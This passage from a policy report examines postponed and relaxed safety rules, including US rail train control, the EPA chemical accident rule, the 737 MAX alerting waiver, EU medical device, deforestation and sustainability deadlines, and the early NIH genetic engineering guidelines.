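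As a temporary substitute, Congress had also told passenger railways in December 2015 to find every curve, bridge and tunnel where the speed limit dropped by more than 20 mph, and to plan how they would warn drivers and enforce the limit there. At DuPont the limit dropped by 49 mph, from 79 to 30. But the line was still being rebuilt when railways sent in their plans, so nobody included the curve, and the FRA did not ask for updates. At a hearing, an NTSB board member asked managers from the agencies involved who had been responsible for making the curve safe, and none of them answered.

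The findings on the DuPont accident include two other relaxations of safety rules. The FRA had grandfathered the train's carriages, letting them stay in service although they did not meet its strength standards. Connections between the carriages broke, and one of these failures led directly to all three deaths. The NTSB found that the FRA's permission contributed to the severity of the accident. It also criticised the FRA for repeatedly postponing a rule that would have required passenger railways to run systematic safety programmes. On this evidence, the exemption for old carriages did as much to determine who died as the missing train control, which received most of the public attention.

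The third crash happened in Cayce, South Carolina, on 4 February 2018. A freight crew left a switch pointing towards the side track where their train was parked. An Amtrak train ran through the switch at 57 mph and hit the freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. PTC is supposed to prevent this kind of accident, and the original deadline for it had passed. The freight company CSX had turned off the ordinary signals for three days to install PTC. FRA's *Collision of Amtrak Train P09103 and CSX Train F77703* concluded that the ordinary signals would have detected the switch's position and stopped the train if they had been working.

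The installation itself was therefore part of the cause. NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train Head-on Collision with Stationary CSX Freight Train* identified the probable cause as CSX's failure to assess and reduce the risk of running trains with the signals off. If CSX had installed PTC by 2015, it would not have been working on the signals in 2018, but it would have had to turn them off earlier and run a similar risk then. Two freight trains had already collided in similar circumstances in Granger, Wyoming, in March 2016. Holding railways to a date they could not meet might have led them to turn off more signals at once, with less preparation.

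Some accidents had nothing to do with the deadline because they happened where the FRA had exempted railways from installing PTC. Two commuter trains, in Hoboken in 2016 and Brooklyn in 2017, failed to stop at the end of the track. One person died and more than 200 were injured. The FRA had granted every request to leave PTC out of such terminals.

### The cost of train control

The railways' best argument was cost, and the regulator's own figures supported it. In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had declined to require positive train control (PTC) because the costs far outweighed the likely safety benefits. After Congress overruled it, the agency estimated that railways would spend about $5.5 billion on installation and $820 million a year on upkeep, as reported in Progressive Railroading's *FRA releases final PTC implementation rule* (2010). Over 20 years, it expected total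 costs of roughly $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, about 20 times the expected safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million.

Sumwalt counted 22 preventable accidents between the 2008 law and early 2018, with 23 deaths, 314 injuries and $126 million in damage. Valuing each death at $10 million and each injury at $1 million puts the total harm at roughly $670 million, or $72 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the cost of upkeep alone. Starting the count a month earlier would add Chatsworth, with its 102 injuries, and more than double the deaths, raising the yearly harm to about $110 million.

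Supporters of PTC answered that it would also help railways run more efficiently. *Positive Train Control* (Resor, Smith and Patel) estimated annual benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion for the large freight railways, against a one-time cost of $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion. The cost estimate was much too low. By 2015 the freight industry expected its largest companies to spend over $9 billion, on a much smaller network than the paper had assumed. If railways had expected the estimated benefits, they would have had a strong reason to install PTC without a law.

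Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found no analysis of alternatives in the congressional record of the 2008 law, although the mandate cost $12.5 billion. Congress set the deadline and the technology in the law within weeks of a major accident, and nobody had shown that the railways could meet either requirement.

At the rate of deaths between 2008 and 2018, the five-year extension would have led to about 12 deaths, or about 30 at the average rate since 1969. Both estimates assume that every railway would otherwise have complied on time and that none had PTC before 2020, so the real figure is probably lower. Five years of upkeep would have cost about $4.1 billion, or at least $137 million per life saved, compared with about $1.6 million for air bags. Someone who thinks the air bag delay was a serious mistake can therefore consistently defend the extension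 for train control.

This reasoning is weak because averages from a few dozen accidents are a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. In 2005 a freight train ran through a misplaced switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, and hit a parked train. Chlorine leaked from a tank car and killed nine people, in a small town in the middle of the night. A similar leak in a large city could kill far more people than all the accidents in Sumwalt's count, which is why Congress included lines carrying poisonous gases. A cost-benefit analysis can account for such a disaster only if somebody estimates how likely it is, and the accident record is too short to do that well.

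### East Palestine and the repealed brake rule

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and a fire broke out. Three days later, officials deliberately released and burned vinyl chloride, a poisonous and flammable gas, from five tank cars. Nobody died, but many residents had to leave their homes. Within days, commentators blamed the accident on the repeal of a federal rule about electronic brakes.

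Ordinary freight brakes work by a change in air pressure that travels along the train, so the rear cars start to brake later than the front ones. Electronic brakes act on every car at once, which shortens the stopping distance and reduces how hard the cars run into each other. In 2015, after several fires on trains carrying crude oil, the US Department of Transportation required electronic brakes on certain trains by 2021 or 2023, depending on the cargo. Congress then ordered the department to study the costs and benefits again. The department concluded in 2017 that the costs exceeded the benefits, and repealed the requirement in 2018, before any train had to comply.

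Although the accident followed an early simplification, the East Palestine train would have had ordinary brakes even if the department had kept the rule. The rule covered only trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid, travelling faster than 30 mph. The East Palestine train carried mixed freight, and Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, pointed out that only three of its cars held flammable liquids. Its vinyl chloride did not count towards the 70 because regulators class it as a gas. The train would not have met even the broader definition that the department proposed in 2014, which started at 20 cars.

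The train derailed because a wheel bearing overheated and failed, which no type of brake would have prevented. Electronic brakes might have kept some of the cars behind the one with the failed bearing on the track. That possibility supports a wider rule than the one the department repealed, but it does not make the repeal a cause of the accident.

### The chemical accident rule

Train control is designed to stop a train directly. Many safety duties are less direct, because they require a company to investigate, plan or bring in an auditor. Most duties on frontier AI developers are of this kind, as are the rules for American chemical plants.

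In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and others who had come to help. The EPA already required about 12,000 plants with dangerous chemicals to have a plan for preventing and handling accidents. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the agency published a stricter rule. Plants would have to hire an outside auditor after an accident and look for the underlying causes of any serious accident or near miss. Refineries and some other plants would have to study whether they could use safer technology. All plants would have to coordinate each year with local emergency services.

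The rule had gaps from the start. Ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded in West, was not on the EPA's list of covered substances, and the EPA did not add it.

In June 2017, under President Trump, the EPA postponed the whole rule by 20 months, to February 2019, saying it needed time to reconsider objections from industry and several states. One objection with some force was that companies had not had a proper chance to comment on federal investigators' finding that somebody had started the fire in West deliberately. The investigators had announced this in May 2016, just before the public comment period on the rule ended.

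A federal appeals court in Washington struck down the postponement in August 2018. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for three months while reconsidering it, and the judges held that the agency could not get around this limit by issuing a separate rule with a longer delay. They also found that the EPA had not properly explained why its earlier reasons for the rule no longer applied, which was essentially the Supreme Court's objection in its 1983 ruling on seat belts and air bags.

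The rule took effect in September 2018, but in December 2019 the EPA published a replacement that removed the main prevention duties before plants had to comply with them. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that many of the 2017 provisions never took effect. The Biden administration restored and expanded much of the rule in 2024, with new compliance dates.

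| Duty | Date in the 2017 rule | After the 2019 rule | Date in the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate yearly with emergency services | March 2018 | Kept, with changes | Already in force |
| Outside audit after an accident | March 2021 | Removed | May 2027 |
| Search for an accident's underlying causes | March 2021 | Removed | May 2027 |
| Study of safer technology | March 2021 | Removed | May 2027 |

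On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut the rule back again. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would change the study of safer technology, and Sidley counts 14 areas of change. By August the comment period had ended and a final rule was due later in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Most lawsuits over the earlier versions are still pending but inactive.

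### Three explosions and their dates

Campaigners against the postponement and the 2019 replacement have pointed to three accidents.

- In Crosby, Texas, on 31 August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut the power at a plant owned by the chemical company Arkema. Refrigeration failed, and organic peroxides heated up and caught fire. People living within a mile and a half had to leave, and 21 people sought medical help.
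- In Philadelphia, on 21 June 2019, a corroded pipe broke at an oil refinery. The leak caused explosions and released more than 5,000 pounds of hydrofluoric acid, which can kill people who breathe it. Nobody was seriously hurt.
- In Port Neches, Texas, on 27 November 2019, butadiene escaped from a ruptured pipe at a plant owned by TPC Group and exploded. Tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes on the day before Thanksgiving.

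The Crosby fire happened during the 20-month postponement, but a plant that followed the 2017 rule exactly would have been in the same position on the day of the flood. The earliest duty in the original timetable, coordination with emergency services, was not due until March 2018, and the organic peroxides that burned were not on the EPA's list.

The court had restored the rule by the time of the other two accidents, and plants already had to coordinate with emergency services. But the duties most likely to have prevented an explosion were not due until March 2021, 21 months after the Philadelphia accident and almost 16 months after Port Neches. The EPA had announced its replacement rule less than a week before the Port Neches explosion, but that rule was not yet in force and had changed nothing at the plant.

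None of the three accidents is therefore evidence that the postponement or the 2019 rule caused harm. The postponement might have contributed if the plants had begun preparing in 2017 for 2021 and then stopped when the EPA postponed the rule, but nobody has shown that they did.

Only accidents since 15 March 2021 could be evidence against the 2019 rule. Under the 2024 rule, the same duties would apply from 10 May 2027, more than six years after the original date, and the 2026 proposal may remove some of them before then. The postponement that led to this gap was for 20 months, and a court overturned it.

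Investigators would find it hard to link even these later accidents to the missing duties. If a corroded pipe burst at a plant in 2023, the plant would have needed an outside audit beforehand only if it had already had an accident. To prevent the burst, the auditor would have had to notice the pipe and the company would have had to replace it in time. If each of those two steps had an even chance, the audit would have prevented one such accident in four. The link to the missing study of safer technology is weaker still, because the 2017 rule required companies to do the study but not to adopt its recommendations.

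The EPA did not estimate how many accidents the 2017 rule would prevent. It counted about 1,500 accidents at covered plants over ten years, with 58 deaths, and estimated the damage at about $275 million a year on average. It expected the rule to cost companies about $130 million a year. To cover that cost, the rule would have to prevent nearly half of the damage, which is a large share for audits and studies to prevent. But as with chlorine on the railways, a ten-year record may not include the most serious kind of accident.

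### The 737 MAX waiver

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. Software that relied on that one sensor then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The false reading also set off several alarms, and the pilots had to work out which problem was real while struggling to keep the nose up.

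In December 2020 Congress passed a law to reform how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. One section barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system separated urgent warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. Most modern airliners already had such a system, but the 737, a design from the 1960s, did not. The MAX versions already in service were exempt. Congress gave Boeing two years because it expected the FAA to certify the last two MAX versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by then.

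The FAA did not finish certifying the MAX 10 in time. Boeing asked for an exemption and said it might cancel the aircraft without one. It argued on safety grounds that airlines use the same pilots for different versions of the 737, so a pilot who flew a MAX 8 and a MAX 10 on the same day would have to switch between two alarm systems. Relatives of people killed in the crashes objected that Congress had passed the rule because of the MAX and was now about to exempt it.

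Congress granted the exemption on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline, for aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. In exchange, it required two changes to every 737 MAX, including the hundreds already flying. One adds a calculated estimate of the angle at which air meets the wing, which the aircraft can compare with its sensor readings. The other lets pilots switch off false stall and speed warnings. Boeing must include both in new aircraft from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must have them in existing aircraft within three years of that certification.

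There is a good case that Congress got more safety than it gave up. The original duty would have improved the alarms in two new versions but not in the MAX 8, the version that crashed twice. The changes Congress obtained apply to all these versions and deal more directly with the false sensor reading that started both accidents. However, a better alerting system would help pilots with a wider range of failures, including ones nobody has anticipated. Accident records can't yet show which approach would improve safety more, because neither exempted version had entered airline service by the end of 2025.

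The bargain's obvious flaw is that Congress tied both dates to the certification of the MAX 10 instead of the calendar, so each delay to that aircraft also postponed the changes to all the others. The FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025, almost seven years after the second crash, so airlines still had no fixed deadline for making the changes to the aircraft they were already flying.

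## Administrative records: European rules postponed more than once

Investigators can sometimes work out what a missing brake or alarm would have done, but for most European product rules the available evidence is administrative. It consists of counts of applications, certificates and authorised testers, and the texts of successive amendments. These records can show whether companies used the extra time to prepare, and whether legislators later kept the duties they had postponed. Since 2020 the European Union has moved deadlines at least twice in each of three sets of rules, which cover medical devices, goods linked to deforestation, and what large companies must do about harm to workers and the environment.

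### Medical devices after the breast implant scandal

In 2010 French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The implants carried the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, because a notified body had certified the company's quality system. The notified body announced its visits in advance, so the company could hide the silicone.

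The European Union responded with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required manufacturers to provide stronger clinical evidence and undergo unannounced audits. Governments also had to reassess every notified body against stricter criteria before it could issue certificates under the new rules. The regulation was to apply from 26 May 2020, but devices with a certificate under the old rules could stay on sale until May 2024.

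In April 2020 legislators postponed the application date by a year because hospitals and manufacturers were busy with the COVID-19 pandemic. Competitiveness had little to do with the decision. Legislators did not change the May 2024 deadline for older devices, and the new application date was not postponed again.

That deadline soon looked impossible to meet. *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, counts 18 authorised bodies in 2020 and 36 in 2022. By October 2022 these bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, while the Commission expected more than 21,000 old certificates to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. Most notified bodies now take 13 to 18 months to issue a new certificate after signing a contract. A manufacturer that had not applied by early 2023 was therefore likely to miss the deadline.

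### Extra time with a condition

In March 2023 the European Union extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and to the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify for the extra time, a manufacturer had to set up a quality system that met the new rules and apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, then sign a contract with that body by 26 September 2024. The device also had to keep meeting the old rules, without significant changes to its design or purpose.

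The old certificates had been due to lapse on the first of these dates. Legislators kept that deadline but required an application by then instead of a certificate, much as American regulators set interim emission limits for 1975 when they postponed the full ones.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys every notified body for the Commission, shows the effect. The totals below are cumulative.

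| Date | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys. The timing of contracts followed the deadlines even more closely. Manufacturers and notified bodies signed about 400 contracts a month in the 11 months to February 2024, about 680 a month from then until October, and about 220 a month over the next eight months. One notified body changed its counting method in that last period, so the true drop was probably a little smaller.

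Many manufacturers evidently waited until they had to act, and the condition made them act more than three years before their final deadline. Notified bodies have also issued certificates faster since February 2024, at about 460 a month compared with about 310 a month over the previous 16 months. By February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies.

These totals don't show how many manufacturers still need a certificate, because one application can lead to several certificates and 9,724 of the applications concern changes to existing certificates.

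The number of applications has grown much more than their quality has improved. In October 2022, 10 of 32 notified bodies reported in the survey that more than half of the applications they received were complete. In February 2026, 14 of 52 did, a slightly lower share. But the share reporting that fewer than a quarter were complete fell from 47% to 29%.

Of the 524 reasons that notified bodies gave for refusing applications, 131 were incomplete files and only 30 were a lack of staff or other resources, although manufacturers often blame delays on a shortage of notified bodies. The count probably understates the shortage because it leaves out manufacturers that a busy notified body turned away before they formally applied. The notified bodies also reported the reasons themselves, and they have little incentive to blame their own lack of capacity.

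The European Union extended the deadlines in a companion regulation on laboratory tests, such as those for HIV, in 2022 and again in 2024. The deadlines now range from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. Ten notified bodies could certify such tests in March 2023 and 19 could by February 2026, so here too the extra time allowed capacity to grow. A condition on manufacturers cannot create notified bodies, which is a reason to set governments separate deadlines for authorising them.

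### Withdrawn devices and missing injury records

The best argument for the 2023 extension was that a strict deadline could hurt patients too. A hospital that can no longer buy a certain catheter may have to use a worse one or postpone an operation. The danger is greatest for devices that few patients need, because their sales may not cover the cost of a new certificate.

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report for national health ministers, describes shortages and withdrawals of critical devices after the new rules began to apply. More than half of medical device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

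But a company that drops one of its 200 kinds of bandage counts the same in that result as one that stops making the only heart valve small enough for a newborn. The law was also meant to cause some withdrawals, since a product whose maker cannot show that it works should leave the market. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know which devices disappeared, whether hospitals had substitutes, and what happened to the patients.

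The evidence on harm from the delay is weaker still. Older devices have stayed on sale years longer without the stronger clinical evidence that the 2017 regulation requires. Their makers have had to report serious incidents under the new rules since May 2021, so that part of the obligation remained. To assess harm from those reports, someone would have to compare injury rates between devices with old certificates and similar devices with new ones.

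Europe has no public record that would allow this comparison. The 2017 regulation provided for a central database, Eudamed, which the Commission had meant to have working by 2020. In November 2025 the Commission announced that four parts of the database would become compulsory from May 2026, but not the part for serious incidents. The absence of known deaths from the extension is therefore weak evidence that it was safe. Another fraud like the one at Poly Implant Prothèse could also go unnoticed for years, as the first did.

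### From more time to fewer duties

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025) notes that certification problems continued despite the extensions. In October 2024 the European Parliament voted to ask the Commission to amend the regulation. After the vote, the centre-left S&D Group said in *S&Ds: Medical device safety is non-negotiable* that it had fought off conservative calls to abolish the renewal of certificates without proper assessment, and that it wanted a thorough study of the consequences before any revision.

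On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a much broader simplification. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, relax the risk classes of certain devices and create a faster route for breakthrough devices. Notified bodies would also have more freedom to decide how and how often to audit manufacturers.

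The Commission published an evaluation of the current rules and an estimate of the savings. It did not publish an impact assessment because it considered the law's key features unchanged. The SEC similarly quantified companies' savings but not investors' losses for the American audit proposal of 2026. An estimate of savings cannot show whether fewer audits would let another dishonest manufacturer go undetected.

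Alongside its cuts, the proposal would strengthen the supervision of notified bodies, which failed in the implant case, and bring more scientific experts into certification. The Council of the European Union records general support among governments, but several were cautious about the combined effect of the relaxations. Some also feared that lower fees for small manufacturers could put notified bodies out of business and bring back the original shortage.

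The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. Parliament's health committee had by then adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which kept most of the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the rules in December.

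The certificate figures show a system that was far too small in 2020 and has grown a great deal since, though it is still slow. Supporters of the proposal can fairly argue that years of extensions proved the rules unworkable, but these figures support only part of that argument. Whether the system still needs fewer duties, or only the time it already has, depends on how many older devices reach the 2027 and 2028 deadlines without a certificate.

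### The deforestation law

The EU's deforestation regulation of 2023 covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. A company may sell these goods in the EU only if nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020 to produce them. It must trace them to the plots of land they came from and file a statement saying it has checked. The duties were to apply from 30 December 2024, and six months later for the smallest companies.

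Many importers and the governments of exporting countries said they needed more time, and in December 2024 legislators gave everyone another year. Parliament had voted to add a category of "no risk" countries with much lighter duties, but dropped it in negotiations with national governments, so the amendment changed only the deadlines.

The extra year was not enough for the Commission itself to get ready. In September 2025 it warned that its computer system might not cope with the number of statements companies would file. A month later it proposed keeping the December date for larger companies, with a six-month pause in checks, and giving the smallest companies more time. Parliament and national governments instead postponed the duties for all companies by another year and this time also reduced them.

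Under the second amendment, only the company that first puts a product on the EU market has to file a full statement. A chocolate maker that buys cocoa from a European importer no longer files its own. The smallest producers in low-risk countries file a single simplified declaration, and books and newspapers are exempt. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) that they were removing unnecessary burdens "while maintaining the objectives" of the law.

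They also ordered a review, which the Commission published on 4 May 2026. ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs* reports the Commission's estimate that yearly compliance costs have fallen from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. The Commission also proposed adding instant coffee and some palm oil derivatives to the list of products and removing leather and retreaded tyres. However, it said it would not reopen the law and the dates would stand, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission publishes simplification review of EUDR* (2026).

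Costs can fall by 75% without protection falling as much. If an importer has properly traced a shipment of cocoa, statements from five more companies add little. But those companies now have less reason to question a careless importer. Removing leather is harder to describe as a paperwork saving, because it exempts a product of cattle farming, a major cause of deforestation, from the law altogether.

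#### What prepared companies lost

Nestlé and Ferrero were among the companies that publicly opposed another postponement in 2025, arguing that it would undermine the investments of companies that had prepared on time. These companies buy cocoa from millions of small farms and had spent years mapping their suppliers. Similar objections had followed the first proposal to delay the law in 2024.

How much companies lost by preparing early depends on whether the European Union delayed a duty or removed it. A trader that mapped its farms for the December 2024 deadline can still use the maps two years later, though it has paid to keep them current while competitors saved that money. A manufacturer that built software to file statements about cocoa it bought within Europe may no longer need it. Published estimates cover what companies in general will save but leave out what early movers spent unnecessarily.

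By October 2026, preparations were still uneven. Mongabay's report series *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026) looks at how soy traders in Brazil, cocoa companies in Ghana and palm oil farmers in Southeast Asia are adapting, and where they fall short. There is no regular official survey like the one for medical devices, so nobody can show whether the two extra years made most companies ready.

#### Forests cleared in the meantime

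Before proposing the law, the Commission estimated that it would spare at least 71,920 hectares of forest a year by 2030. Two years at that rate would be about 144,000 hectares, roughly the area of Greater London. The area of forest lost to the delay is probably smaller, because the law would have taken several years to have its full effect and some producers can sell their goods elsewhere.

Unusually, legislators kept 31 December 2020 as the cut-off for clearing forest when they postponed the law's application date. A farmer who cleared land in 2025 could sell crops from it in Europe that year, but not once the duties apply. A longer delay therefore does not add to the number of permanently exempt farms, whereas longer delays to the rules for cars and medical devices do add to the number of permanently exempt products. The fixed cut-off deters clearing only if farmers believe that the law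 will eventually apply, and each postponement gives them more reason to doubt it.

### Sustainability reporting and due diligence

Two directives (EU laws that national parliaments must write into their own law) are the clearest case of rules being delayed and then cut. One, from 2022, requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The other, from 2024, is closer to a safety duty. It requires large companies to look for and prevent serious harm, such as forced labour or dangerous factories, in their own operations and among their suppliers.

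On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed two amendments to both laws. The first became known as the "stop-the-clock" directive, and legislators adopted it in less than seven weeks. It gave another two years to companies that had not yet started reporting, and postponed the due diligence duties of the largest companies from July 2027 to July 2028.

The second amendment cut the duties themselves. Legislators agreed on it in December 2025 and adopted it in February 2026. The reporting duty had covered most companies with more than 250 employees, and now covers only those with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Legislators raised the due diligence threshold from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also removed a common EU rule on compensation for victims and the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, and postponed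 the start of the due diligence duties again, to July 2029.

A company with 2,000 employees and a turnover of €600 million would originally have had to begin due diligence in July 2029. The stop-the-clock directive did not change that date, but ten months later the company was no longer covered by the due diligence directive. A company with 800 employees that stopped preparing its first sustainability report in April 2025 saved money that similar companies spent preparing reports they would never have to publish. Experiences like these give companies more reason to wait the next time the European Union announces a pause.

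The Commission proposed the delay and the cut to the rules on the same day, so the delay did not cause the cut, even though it came first. Companies that read both proposals had fair warning. The Commission wanted the delay so that companies would not spend money complying with rules that legislators were about to change, which was sensible given the planned cut.

### Whether delay becomes reduction

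| Postponement | Condition for extra time | Cut to the duties | When the postponed duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, 2020 | None | None for more than five years | Since May 2021 for new devices |
| Medical devices, 2023 | Apply by May 2024, sign a contract by September 2024 | Proposed in December 2025 | End of 2027 or 2028 for older devices |
| Deforestation, 2024 | None | Adopted a year later | Postponed again before they applied |
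| Deforestation, 2025 | None | In the same amendment | From 30 December 2026 |
| Sustainability, April 2025 | None | Adopted ten months later | Reporting from 2028, due diligence from July 2029 |

In four of the five cases, legislators adopted a cut, or the Commission proposed one, within three years. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the sample is biased because rules postponed more than once exclude any law that legislators postponed once and then enforced as written. The pandemic delay comes closest to that pattern, since the new date was kept and the duties stayed the same. That delay had a clear, temporary cause outside the law.

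The deforestation law is the best evidence that a delay can lead to a cut that legislators did not plan. In 2024 they considered lighter duties but dropped them, and a year later they adopted different reductions. The delay may have contributed, as policy feedback theory predicts, because no company was yet complying and inspectors had not yet blocked any shipments under the law. But the European elections of June 2024 had also moved Parliament to the right, and the weak computer system gave the Commission a practical reason to want fewer statements. Either of these could have led to the cuts without the first delay.

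Attaching conditions to a postponement seems to help companies prepare more than it protects the duties from cuts. Of the five postponements, only the device extension required companies to act by the original date, and most of its measurable progress followed from that requirement. Less than three years later, the Commission still proposed to reduce the duties. Legislators could have set a similar condition for the deforestation rules, for example by asking importers to register and submit maps of their main suppliers by December 2025. This would have exposed the problem with the computer system earlier, although it could not have fixed it.

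Such a condition would have made little sense for the sustainability laws, because companies would have been preparing for rules that legislators expected to change. The stated reason for a postponement therefore helps predict what will follow. A delay to put a specific missing part in place, such as notified bodies, can end when that part exists, whereas a pause while legislators reconsider the content gives companies good reason to expect weaker duties.

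Enforcement has hardly begun for most of these rules. New medical devices have needed certificates under the 2017 regulation since 2021, and the largest listed companies published their first sustainability reports in 2025. No company has yet had to comply with the due diligence directive or the deforestation law's main duties. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reports that the deforestation duties are due to take effect on 30 December 2026, two years after the date legislators originally chose. National inspectors will then be able to check shipments against the maps for the first time.

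## Laboratory evidence before relaxation: the genetic engineering guidelines

In 1976 the US government issued strict safety rules for genetic engineering, and between 1978 and 1982 it removed most of them. This is probably the strongest example in favour of simplifying early. Scientists had studied some of the feared dangers in the laboratory, the government loosened the rules in stages, and no known outbreak followed. But critics have argued that the scientists chose tests likely to come out in their favour, and the most famous results appeared only after the government had first loosened the rules.

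### From Asilomar to the first rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the method. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and a piece of DNA from another species, such as a frog or a human, attaches to the cut ends. Researchers put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. The bacterium usually gains no more than one gene, but one can be enough for it to produce human insulin.

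The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another scientist phoned to warn that the hybrid might end up in bacteria that live in people, and Berg put off that part of the work. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

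About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes how they agreed on the last morning to resume most experiments with safeguards and to keep deferring a few. They had very little data. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that they expected their first estimates of risk to be intuitive and wanted scientists to reassess them as knowledge grew. They therefore planned from the beginning to relax the safeguards if the evidence supported it.

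The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. NIH banned some experiments and set two kinds of containment for the others. Physical containment had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 also required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory.
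- P4 required airtight cabinets, which researchers reached into through built-in gloves. One of the first P4 laboratories was a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept since the 1920s. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Under the EK2 standard, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory, so a spill of a billion could leave up to ten that did.

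### Pressure from scientists, companies and Europe

Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regretted that molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infection. The problem had been obvious at Asilomar, where Ephraim Anderson, who had investigated epidemics of gut disease, asked members of one panel whether they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little.

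NIH had also forgotten to include a procedure for changing the guidelines. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, and during that time researchers needed NIH's approval for every change to a project.

Meanwhile, Congress considered making the rules law and extending them to private companies. Talbot counted 16 bills in 1977, while Fredrickson counted 12. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties, and scientific organisations soon began lobbying against it. Two bills passed their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 Senator Stevenson introduced a much milder bill, which would have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on that bill either, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA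 Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and some asked NIH for permission to grow engineered bacteria in batches of more than ten litres. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH. Commercial interest was growing quickly. Bacteria could already make insulin and growth hormone, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms.

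European scientists also used competition as an argument. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces the influence of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists. In 1977 EMBO's advisory committee and French officials approved an experiment with DNA from a respiratory virus in a P3 laboratory. American rules required the stricter P4 containment for it, and few P4 laboratories existed. That December, an EMBO representative told NIH's public hearing that Europeans were already doing research that Americans could not. Once NIH had relaxed its rules, EMBO urged European governments to follow, arguing that stricter rules would now put Europeans at a disadvantage.

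### Testing the danger

To start an epidemic, an engineered bacterium would have to escape, survive in people or pass its new DNA to bacteria that could survive there, and then make somebody ill. Scientists studied these steps separately.

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts on infection reviewed what was known about K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous strain. Some participants later wrote to NIH that the workshop had not settled whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut. In January 1978, virologists meeting at Ascot in England concluded that growing viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less so.

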